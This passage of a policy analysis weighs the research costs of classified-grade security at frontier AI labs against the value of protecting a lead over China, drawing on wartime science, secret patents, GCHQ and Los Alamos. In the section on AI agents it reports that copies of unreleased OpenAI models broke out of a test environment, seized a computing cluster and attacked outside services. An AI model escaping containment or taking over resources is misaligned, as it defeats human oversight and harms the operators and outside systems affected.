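| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times | 1.62 | 8% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.29 | 27% |
| No AI | Same | 1.00 | 44% |

On these figures, a project with tools three months out of date would be 8 percent slower, and one with tools six months out of date would be 27 percent slower. Some of the rise in code came from people learning to use the models better, so the models' own effect is probably smaller than the table suggests. But a 14-month delay like the one for GPT-4 would still have slowed a project greatly in 2026.

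This problem would mostly affect government laboratories, universities and small companies. They could ask a frontier company to install its model on their network, but the company would have to trust them with its weights. They could instead run a model with public weights, but it would probably be less capable than the best private ones.

### AI agents on the protected network

A frontier project could use its own AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to reduce the other problems an air gap causes. An agent might write a replacement for a small outside package faster than security staff could review the original. Agents could also check incoming code before a person reviews it.

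Anthropic is already doing something similar on its ordinary networks. It is replacing third-party parts of its software with its own code to make its weights harder to steal, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). With human programmers alone, this would take much time away from research. If Claude writes most of the code, much of the remaining work is testing, and the company depends less on packages that outsiders would have to update.

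Agents can also do more of the research. IFP describes an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent in five to seven days, while two human researchers achieved 23 percent in a similar amount of time. Agents don't need clearances or housing near the data center, so they could reduce the damage from losing researchers who refuse to work in a SCIF, at least on problems where a test shows whether an idea worked.

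But agents make some security rules take up much more staff time. Suppose a team of ten makes ten code changes a day in total, and two colleagues spend 20 minutes each approving every change. The reviews take 6.7 of the team's 80 working hours, or about 8 percent. If agents help the team make 80 changes a day, the reviews take 53 hours, or two thirds of the team's time. Aschenbrenner's proposal that several people should approve any code before it runs would therefore take far more time now than when he made it in 2024. The SL5 draft avoids much of this work by requiring less human review outside the weight enclaves.

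If a project requires approval for less of its code, it has to trust its AI agents more. IFP reports that in July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. An air gap could have stopped the attacks on outside services, but not the takeover of the cluster. A project might therefore need some of the slower checks even if it didn't fear foreign spies.

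### Anthropic's six-week delay

The delay that Anthropic's Amodei announced on November 30, 2026 is the best recent example of a frontier company giving up development time partly for security. The company put off pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay shows which parts of a lab's work can continue while it improves its security. It doesn't show how much an air gap or guarded rooms would slow research, because Anthropic didn't add either.

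| Stopped or limited | Continued |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next frontier model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and development |
| General release of new frontier models, until filters against misuse improve | Sale of existing Claude models |
| Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research, for its first 14 days | Research with models already in use |

The decisions to restrict release and early use were separate, and neither was mainly meant to prevent theft. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

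Over the previous few months, the company had also transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards for an indefinite period. Most came from the teams that train the models and run them efficiently. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It hasn't said how many will work on security.

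According to Rojas, Amodei said in a footnote that smaller-scale research would make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. If so, the next model will probably arrive several weeks late. That could matter a good deal, because Anthropic's American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead. But OpenAI took a similar step with its own next model, so Anthropic may lose less than six weeks to its closest competitor.

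Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But the company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and other news could have affected the price.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was a real sacrifice. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining another group of models and already be planning to use its chips for the later stages of their training. Nothing public rules this out. Even if Anthropic did intend a sacrifice, researchers can still use the chips for smaller experiments.

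### Why a 14-day wait could cost more than six weeks

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much Anthropic's decisions would delay powerful AI. Lifland's median estimate is that the six-week delay in pretraining would set powerful AI back by only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would have a much larger effect if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research.

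In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days to prevent AI from building ever more capable successors without people. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how much a wait would delay superintelligence, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
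|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
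| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The six-week delay happens once, and research continues during it, but researchers work without the help of the company's next model. If that model would have made research 6 percent faster, the company loses a little over two days of progress over the 42 days.

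The 14-day wait repeats with every new model, including those that arrive when AI does almost all the research. Suppose each model in that period works twice as fast as the one before. During a 14-day wait, the old model does only as much research as the new one would do in seven days, so the company loses a week. After four models, it has lost four weeks. The loss isn't larger because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock give the same basic reason.

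This arithmetic is much simpler than the AI Futures model, but it shows that the result depends most on how much the next model would speed up research. If Anthropic's next model would have made research 20 percent faster, six weeks without it would set research back a week, not two or three days. That is possible, given METR's evidence that AI has already sped up research considerably. The estimates for the waiting periods could also be too high, because Lifland assumed that the 60- to 90-day wait would apply to every small improvement to a model. A company that had to wait only after major releases would lose less time.

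The small estimate for the pretraining delay is compatible with Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial". Amodei was comparing the date of Anthropic's next model with its rivals' dates. Lifland was estimating when AI would become dangerous, and much of the research leading to dangerous AI can continue while one training run is delayed. A company could fall most of six weeks behind in the competition for customers and still develop dangerous AI only a few days later than it otherwise would have.

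For classified-grade security, this suggests that stopping one training run to improve protections slows research less than repeatedly keeping new models from the researchers who need them. If security staff took two weeks to approve each model for use on an air-gapped network, they would in effect impose Anthropic's waiting period. If they took two months, the project could lose a large part of a 6- to 12-month lead. Training the models on the same network where researchers use them would avoid the transfer, though not necessarily the approval. A small company that had to stop all its research to work on security, as Painter described, would lose the whole six weeks.

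Lifland's estimate of 2 to 3 days is for a late training run, and he doesn't mention the staff who changed jobs. Their absence might cause a longer delay. If they made up 10 percent of the people who improve Anthropic's models, and output fell in proportion, the slowdown would be about 6 percent by Greenblatt's formula, or nearly three weeks of lost progress over a year. The 10 percent is invented, and the loss would be smaller if AI agents took over some of the work those staff used to do.

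## What research loses when outside contact is cut

Researchers on an air-gapped network could still read papers and code published by others, though checks would delay access. They would be much less free to publish their own work, ask outsiders for help, invite visitors or watch customers use a new model.

The leading AI companies already withhold most of their methods, so they have less left to lose than a university laboratory would.

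| Outside contact | Frontier company today | At ISL4 or ISL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading open research | Immediate | Continues, after checks |
| Publishing methods | Little | Less, and only after review |
| Outside software | Staff download it, report faults and send back improvements | Comes in after review; little goes back |
| Visitors and recruits | Fairly open, including to foreigners | Closer vetting; at ISL5, national clearances |
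| Customers | Use new models soon after training | Might get only older models, run at less protected sites |

The best measurements of how losing outside contact affects research come from other sciences, mostly from cases where contact was cut more completely than it would be for a guarded AI project.

### When the journals stopped arriving

Before the First World War, Harvard's library received a German chemistry journal about 26 days after publication. By 1917 the delay was about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it was still about 100. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, scientists from the Allied countries boycotted those from Germany and its partners until 1926.

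In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used the break in scientific contact that began with World War I to measure how much scientists depend on foreign work. They followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930, comparing those in fields that had relied on the best research from enemy countries with those in fields that had relied on the best research from home. American biochemists, for example, had drawn heavily on German research. About 32 percent of their references to leading papers were to work from enemy countries, compared with 6 percent for American biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists' yearly output of papers in top journals fell by about a third relative to the biologists'.

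The war disrupted research in many other ways, but Iaria and colleagues give good reasons to blame lost contact for much of the fall. The result held when they excluded chemists, some of whom had gone to work on poison gas, and when they controlled for each country's war deaths. Scientists also kept citing enemy papers from before the war at about the usual rate, so they probably left out newer ones because they hadn't seen them, not because they refused to cite them.

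Scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of foreign papers lost about twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 percent. The drop in papers per scientist was also 5 to 15 times as large among the more productive half of scientists as among the less productive half. A frontier AI lab depends on very good researchers who use the newest ideas, so isolation this complete would probably hurt it badly. By Greenblatt's formula, a project whose researchers accomplished a third less would slow down by about 20 percent.

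But a guarded project would keep most of the access to outside research that the biochemists lost. Suppose its security staff hold every outside paper for a week. If better methods halve a model's computing needs every eight months, as RAND reported, a project that is a week behind on every method needs about 2 percent more computing power. A project 500 days behind needs about four times as much. The increase from a week's delay should actually be under 2 percent, because a frontier lab makes many of its discoveries itself.

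The project would still lose much of its personal contact with outside researchers, and the wartime evidence can't separate the effect of losing contact from the effect of losing journals. By 1927, German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before the war, yet the scientists who had depended on enemy research had not regained their relative position by 1930. Losing conversations may have hurt them as much as losing journals. They may also have moved to less fruitful problems during the break and stayed with them.

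On the question of who keeps the lead, the study may apply more to rivals than to the guarded project. If the project makes the best discoveries and keeps them from leaking, its rivals are in the position of the American biochemists. That benefit of secrecy could offset part of the slowdown. However, American labs already publish little, so Chinese rivals would lose only what they now get through leaks and theft, and they could make some of the same discoveries themselves.

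### Eleven thousand secret patents

From July 1940, the American patent office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm national defense. The inventor could offer the invention to the government, but anyone who disclosed it without permission risked losing the patent and, from 1941, up to two years in prison. The office issued more than 11,000 of these orders during the Second World War, on roughly one in 25 applications. It lifted nearly all of the remaining orders on November 30, 1945.

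Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that date to study how secrecy affected later inventions. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from June 1945 for only about five months. He compared secret patents with non-secret ones from the same year and technical class, then checked how the gap changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. Simply comparing secret and open patents would have been misleading, because officials tended to choose the more important inventions for secrecy.

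Among firms outside the government's wartime research program, later patents were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to cite a secret patent filed in 1945 than one filed in 1940, in adjusted estimates. The longer secrecy of the 1940 patents apparently kept others from building on them. The gap appeared mostly in patents filed three or four years after the original, then faded. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-up inventions was lost, but that inventors did not permanently forget the original ideas.

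Firms under contract to the government program showed no such effect. They could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, and they had a customer who wanted the results. A guarded AI project with government support might resemble these contractors more than a small company whose invention the patent office had ordered kept secret. Secrecy also had no clear effect on how often firms' later patents cited their own secret ones, so firms seem to have kept building on what they already knew.

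Most of the missing inventions would therefore have come from people other than the original inventor. Some could have been foreign competitors, whom the policy was meant to hold back. Others were American firms whose improvements the original inventor might have used. A frontier company that withholds its methods already gives up most of the improvements it could have gained from others building on its work.

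Secrecy also changed what firms worked on. Gross compares firms outside the government program by the share of their wartime patent applications in a field that were under secrecy orders. He estimates that firms with nearly all of their applications under orders were about 40 percentage points less likely to file a patent in that field between 1946 and 1950 than firms with hardly any, relative to their records before the war. The gap was still about 26 points in the late 1950s. Gross thinks research itself probably fell, though some firms may have kept inventing and stopped filing patents. He would expect large firms to be the ones that switched from patents to trade secrets, but small firms reacted most.

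Part of the reason may be that firms couldn't sell what they had invented. Gross searched the product catalogs of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for chemical terms that first appeared in wartime patents. Almost no terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogs, compared with about a tenth of the terms from patents that officials never reviewed for secrecy. An AI company would face a similar loss if it had to keep its newest model off the market. But Gross suggests that firms that already protect their work through secrecy may suffer less, and may even gain if secrecy orders hold back their competitors.

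The secrecy orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. Technical words from the titles of secret patents spread in books only after the government lifted the orders. This evidence covers only public knowledge, and foreign spies may have known more.

Gross could not establish how much the secrecy orders hurt American invention overall. The fields with the most orders, such as radar and synthetic rubber, were growing quickly before and after the war. They might have grown faster without the orders, but he had no good comparison group to test this.

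### Fewer collaborators in China

A more recent case involves contact between people rather than access to documents. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's medical research, asked universities to investigate scientists who might have hidden foreign support. Most of the known cases involved China.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compares 35,140 American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries but not in China. After 2018, the first group's output of medical papers fell by about 2 percent relative to the second group's. Citations to those papers fell by about 10 percent, which suggests that the scientists' work had less influence.

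Citations may exaggerate the damage, because other scientists might have avoided citing people with ties to China, a possibility Jia and colleagues could not rule out. The pandemic also made it harder to work with Chinese laboratories, although the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic. The data may also understate the damage, because they end in 2021 and many abandoned projects would not have produced papers until later. According to the economist Britta Glennon, quoted in R&D World, a large body of research finds that losing a collaborator permanently reduces a researcher's productivity.

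Most of the affected scientists had not been accused of anything. The publicly known cases involved 214 people by July 2021, less than 1 percent of the first group's size. Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, most of whom said the investigations had harmed their research. Several had lost access to students, laboratories or machines in China. Others had changed topics because a mistake in reporting a collaboration now seemed too risky. Scientists of Chinese heritage felt this pressure more strongly, which matters for AI labs because many of their researchers are Chinese nationals.

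If researchers at a guarded project lost 10 percent of their output in this way, the slowdown would be about 6 percent by Greenblatt's formula. The true loss could easily be smaller, since AI companies already restrict what their staff may tell outsiders. Citations to medical papers are also only a rough guide to progress in AI.

But contact with outsiders also helps with recruiting. Many of the scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed had found talented students and junior researchers through their collaborations. An AI lab can learn a lot about a possible recruit by working with them for a summer. If every visitor needed a clearance that took a year, the lab would have to choose more of its staff from résumés and interviews.

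Reading papers can't fully replace asking questions. Suppose a researcher's new training method works well on small models but fails on large ones. Someone at another company may have seen the same failure and could explain it in five minutes, but the researcher can't describe the problem without revealing her method. The explanation may not be in any paper, because people seldom write up what went wrong. Researchers at frontier companies already have this problem with their most valuable methods. Strict security would extend it to the smaller problems they can still discuss with friends elsewhere.

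The same applies to outside software. Engineers often fix a fault in an open-source package and send the correction to its developers, who include it in the next version. If the guarded project could not send corrections out, its engineers would have to reapply them to every new version. AI agents could do much of this work, so it would probably be a minor burden in 2026.

The investigations may have harmed China as well. Jia and colleagues found that the fields with the largest estimated citation losses also grew more slowly afterward in both countries, compared with 48 others. The relationship was somewhat steeper for China, but it is only a correlation and can't show which country lost more overall. A break in contact that slows the leader by 6 percent won't shrink its lead if it slows the rival just as much. A guarded American lab could not count on an equal slowdown, because Chinese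 labs could still talk to one another and to everyone else.

### Public-key cryptography in secret

During the 1960s, armed forces had to deliver huge numbers of secret keys to the senders and receivers of their coded messages. James Ellis, of GCHQ's communications security branch, wondered whether two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret. In January 1970 he proved that they could, at least in principle, using what is now called public-key cryptography. The receiver would make up a secret number, calculate a second number from it and send out only the second. Anyone could then use the second number to encode a message that only someone who knew the first could decode.

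Ellis admitted that his number theory was too weak to turn the proof into a practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product, and the message is secure because it is hard to work out the two primes from the product. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a shared key over an open line. Researchers in the United States later rediscovered all of this without knowing about the British work.

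| Discovery | GCHQ | Open research |
|---|---|---|
| The general idea | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| A method based on multiplying primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 |
| A method for agreeing on a shared key | Williamson, paper of August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |

GCHQ began to release its papers in 1997, and Whitfield Diffie accepted that the British had made the same inventions, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. The agency was about six years ahead on the idea and nearly three and a half years ahead on the first practical method. Secrecy evidently didn't prevent a small group from making a major discovery first. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis explains that cryptographers work in closed communities so that they have enough contact with one another to keep up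 the quality of their work. Wartime Los Alamos relied on a similar arrangement.

GCHQ seems to have made little use of its lead. Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* argues that the British did not see the discovery as a way to manage keys, and that digital signatures, which let a receiver check who sent a message, never occurred to them. People securing a military didn't run into the problems that businesses and private individuals would have brought them. The claim about key management may be too strong, since Ellis's history begins with the armed forces' trouble managing keys. Ellis also declined to discuss applications, so outsiders can't be sure how much the agency did with the idea.

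Ellis also misjudged how close the Americans were to a practical method. In July 1976, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, he wrote a classified paper on the idea that Diffie and Martin Hellman had published. He agreed that it could work but thought they had little idea how to make it practical. They found a method a month later. Ellis knew what the Americans had published, while they knew nothing of his work, but he could not tell from their publications what they were about to discover. A guarded AI project that judged its lead from rivals' papers and released models could make the same mistake, and might accept more slowdown than its actual lead allowed.

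An AI company's customers are the nearest equivalent to the businesses and individuals whom GCHQ never served. They try a model on problems its developers hadn't considered, and their complaints show where it fails. A company that kept its newest model on an air-gapped network would still hear from users of its older models, but some of what it learned would be out of date. This would matter little if the company mainly wanted the new model for AI research, but much more if it hoped to find other uses for it.

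### Los Alamos after the missing hard drives

Scientists at Los Alamos, still a secret weapons laboratory in 1999, were used to clearances and guarded vaults. Their trouble came from two security scandals. In the first, the government suspected Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there, of spying for China. He lost his job in 1999 and spent months in jail, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and in September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information.

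The second began in May 2000, when staff noticed that two hard drives holding sensitive information about nuclear weapons were missing from a vault. Each was about the size of a deck of cards. Staff told the laboratory's senior managers only on June 1, more than three weeks later. The drives turned up behind a photocopier on June 16, and nobody could say where they had been.

The government asked two former members of Congress, Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, to review what had happened. In *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000), they reported that events had "devastated morale and productivity" at the laboratory. FBI agents had put crime-scene tape in the scientists' workspace, and some employees had taken out second mortgages to pay their lawyers. Like the supporters of security by accomplishment, they thought perfect security was useless if the laboratory stopped producing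 anything worth protecting.

The report doesn't measure the fall in output. Its evidence came from interviews, a questionnaire and meetings with staff, who had good reason to be angry. It also attributes the damage to the combined effect of the Lee affair, the search for the drives and a recent fire, so readers can't tell how much was due to security.

Some rules stopped work directly. Employees could not run computer programs that took longer than the time between bathroom breaks, presumably because nobody was allowed to leave the computer unattended. An AI lab with the same rule could hardly train a model, since a large training run lasts for weeks. Baker and Hamilton wanted the laboratory to consult its scientists before changing the rules, which might have caught this problem.

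Fear of punishment also made the laboratory less secure. One employee recalled that when officials encouraged staff to report security violations, staff reported more of them, and the officials then went after them. Others said they no longer wanted to talk to security staff. Baker and Hamilton recommended ending the "zero tolerance" policy so that people would admit mistakes while there was still time to fix them. An AI lab may gain more security from researchers who quickly report a lost laptop than from additional locks.

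The effect on recruitment is harder to judge. One employee told Baker and Hamilton that the emphasis on punishment had cost the laboratory half of its computing-science staff in three years. The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* (2000) also described an exodus from the main computer-science group, but attributed it to better-paid jobs in private companies. It also reported that more candidates were turning down offers from Los Alamos. Both explanations could be right, because people who are unhappy at work are more likely to accept a better-paid job elsewhere.

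AI researchers in 2026 are in much the same position as those computer scientists. A physicist who designed nuclear weapons had few other places to do that work, but an AI researcher who disliked the conditions at a guarded project could move to a rival company within weeks and take what she knew with her. A project that treated its staff as suspects could therefore lose some of its best people and leak its methods.

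## How long the lead is and how much of it theft would take

A project can slow down without falling behind only if it has a lead, and security makes up for the delay only by preventing thefts that would have shortened that lead. Estimates from 2026 mostly put Chinese models four to nine months behind American ones. It is much less certain how much of that lead spies could erase, because Chinese companies have several other ways to catch up.

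### Estimates of the lead over China

Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match American scores on it. It found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A later Epoch AI comparison covers models whose weights anyone can download, many of them Chinese. In the first months of 2026, the best of these trailed the best private models by an average of four months.

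The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing center, combines results in a similar way but includes some tests that the public can't see. CAISI (2026) found in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 in June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), overall it matched an American model from six months earlier, and in hacking it matched one from four months earlier.

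Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the same model was four to seven months behind in hacking. Earlier open models had been six to ten months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry calculated for Epoch AI that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

Officials and executives give similar figures. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that in June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the lead at six to nine months.

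| Estimate | What it compares | Chinese or open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best American and Chinese models | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Best private and open models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
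| Barry, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Sacks, June 2026 | General judgment | 6 to 9 months |
| Amodei, 2026 | General judgment | 6 to 12 months |

### Why some estimates show almost no lead

Several well-known reports found that China had nearly caught up with the US. Stanford University's AI Index put the two countries' best models only 2.7 percent apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year.

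The gap between two models' test scores is a poor guide to how many months apart they are, because many tests have become too easy to separate the best models. On a set of difficult science questions, CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites whole programs in another programming language, the scores were 78 and 44. Averaging many tests like the science questions would make the two models look nearly equal.

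Developers can also choose which test results they publish. V4 Pro looked only two months behind on the tests DeepSeek selected, but eight months behind on a set CAISI had committed to in advance. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

Different tests can give very different estimates of the American lead, as happened with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest American models in a coding contest. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot published, and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12. A week after the announcement, the British and American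 institutes released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 failed to take full control of a target program in any of their 41 hacking tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

The gap is also larger on long tasks, which are closer to real work. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on short hacking problems and a seven-month-old one on attacks that took many steps.

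All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Noahpinion, an economics blog, points out that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in January 2026, began using it internally in February and released a preview to selected partners in April. A Chinese model that matched it in August would have been four months behind the release but seven months behind the end of training. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, though according to Noahpinion, Zhipu probably releases its models sooner after training because it worries less about misuse.

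The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) said in a November joint report with the House's China committee that Americans could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in hacking. Its main example was a Zhipu model that built attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is close to the lower estimates in the table, so the example shows that the lead is short but not that it has gone.

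The lead in computing power is much larger than the lead in models. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Anthropic cites a projection, based on company plans, that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Two countries with equally good models could therefore run very different numbers of copies. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap may be widening. China's shortage of chips would be a greater disadvantage if AI did more of the AI research.

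Six to nine months is a reasonable estimate of the whole American lead in late 2026. This adds a month or two to the lead found in most tests, to account for models that American companies haven't released. The lead in hacking could be a little shorter.

### The gap between American companies

American companies are much closer to one another. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost exactly matched that score three and a half months later, in November, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed both that month with 154.0. In December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, within the margin of error of Google's.

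For comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 that September, still below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3 from April.

An American company's lead over its closest American rival is at most about four months, and the leader often changes. A security program that delayed one company by three months could put it behind an American rival while the United States as a whole stayed ahead of China. Preventing espionage would do little to protect a company's lead over its American rivals, because American companies learn from one another mainly by hiring each other's staff and studying each other's products.

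### What stolen weights are worth

A stolen model is most useful on the day of the theft. Suppose a Chinese company is eight months behind an American project and copies its newest model. The company catches up immediately, but the Americans keep improving their models while the stolen one stays the same. After three months the company is three months behind, and after eight months its own research has produced an equally good model, so the stolen one no longer helps.

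The average lead then depends on how often the thief succeeds.

| Thefts of the newest model | Average lead | Share of the lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | None |
| One every two years | 6.7 months | 17% |
| One a year | 5.3 months | 33% |
| Two a year | 3 months | 63% |

Aschenbrenner's assumption that thieves would take nearly everything would need almost continuous access to the weights.

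The table assumes that spies copy each model as soon as it is finished. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that a thief who waits for the public release gets a model that the company has already been using internally for months. A thief who copied Mythos's weights in April would have taken a three-month-old model, with three months less of useful life left.

The thief's supply of chips further limits the gain from theft. A company with a tenth of its victim's computing power can run about a tenth as many copies of the stolen model. That is plenty for planning a cyberattack, but much less useful for serving millions of customers or running thousands of automated AI researchers.

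But the table leaves out what the thief could learn from the model. The thief could train its own models on an unlimited number of the stolen model's answers, without accounts that the victim might close, or continue training from the stolen weights. If the model speeds up research, it would speed up the thief's research too. Kwa's figures for Anthropic imply that moving from tools six months out of date to the newest ones makes research about 37 percent faster. Anthropic says Chinese companies already use American models in their research despite being barred from them, which would give them some of this benefit. To get the rest, they would have to steal a model that nobody outside the company can use.

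### What stolen insights are worth

Stolen insights help a thief only once it has trained a new model with them. Epoch AI gives three months as an example of how long a training run takes, and the leader keeps advancing during that time. So even a company that learned every American method on the day it was discovered would trail by about three months, plus any time it spent getting the methods to work.

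At the rate of improvement RAND reported, a company eight months behind on methods would get twice as much out of its chips if it stole everything it was missing. This would be valuable, but it would make up for only a small part of a tenfold shortage of computing power.

The gain would be larger if Chinese companies are further behind on methods than their models suggest. If they have kept up through distillation and good engineering but are two years behind on secret methods, the same theft would be worth an eightfold increase in computing power. Outsiders can't easily tell how far behind they are, since neither side publishes its best methods.

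Insights are also easier to steal than weights, and they keep their value longer. They remain useful until someone finds a better method. In 2023, according to AI Frontiers, a hacker with no known link to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models.

### What Soviet spies gained

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best historical test of how much time theft can save. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted about four years.

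Fuchs and another Los Alamos physicist, Theodore Hall, separately told the Soviets about the plutonium bomb, and Fuchs described its design in detail. The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Soviet scientists also had their own design, which they tested in 1951. It was lighter and nearly twice as powerful, but copying a bomb that had already worked was safer for a program under pressure from Stalin.

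The spies could not supply uranium, reactors or plutonium, so Soviet engineers had to find ore, build an industry and wait for the first production reactor, which started in 1948. Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, reportedly thought that uranium Soviet troops found in Germany in 1945 had saved about a year. The nearest equivalent to that uranium in AI is smuggled chips.

Soviet leaders also feared that the Americans had planted false information, so their scientists repeated many of the measurements, which used up some of the time the theft had saved. An AI company could check a stolen training method much faster by trying it on a small model.

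In 1951, the congressional committee that oversaw American atomic energy concluded that spying had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway wrote in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that, on the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. If so, the American monopoly would have lasted 5.5 to 7.5 years, and theft shortened it by about 25 to 45 percent.

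These are informed guesses about a program that never existed. They also cover only one weapon, although the United States had a large stockpile by 1949. But they suggest that the leader keeps more than half its lead even after spies steal a detailed design from inside the laboratory, if the follower still has to build the factories.

Model weights are more like a finished bomb than a bomb design, since a thief needs only chips to use them. That makes theft more dangerous in AI than it was in the nuclear race. However, rivals can also learn from an AI model without stealing it, by buying a subscription and studying how the model behaves, which the Soviets could not do with the American bomb.

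### Other ways to catch up

Perfect security against spies would still leave Chinese companies several ways to close the gap. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists espionage as one of several American sources of Chinese capability, alongside smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, returning researchers and the use of American models as research tools. The paper gives distillation the most attention because it may matter a great deal and its authors think companies could do something about it.

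MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) from exchanges with Claude for distillation, according to Epoch AI. Distilling much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models took only about 4 billion. The largest of these models scored 94 percent on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97, but only 62 percent on difficult science questions, compared with R1's 72. The smallest scored 34 percent on the science questions. Distillation passes on some skills much better than others, and very small models can't learn everything from it.

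Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks the tenfold gap in computing power by a factor of several but doesn't close it. If so, distillation is worth more than stealing eight months of American methods, which would only double what the thief's chips could do. But the evidence is thin and comes largely from particular tests.

The House Homeland Security Committee likewise concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, and added that American firms help supply Chinese developers with training data. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at hacking. One possible reason is that American companies block many answers about hacking, so a model trained on the rest would learn little about it.

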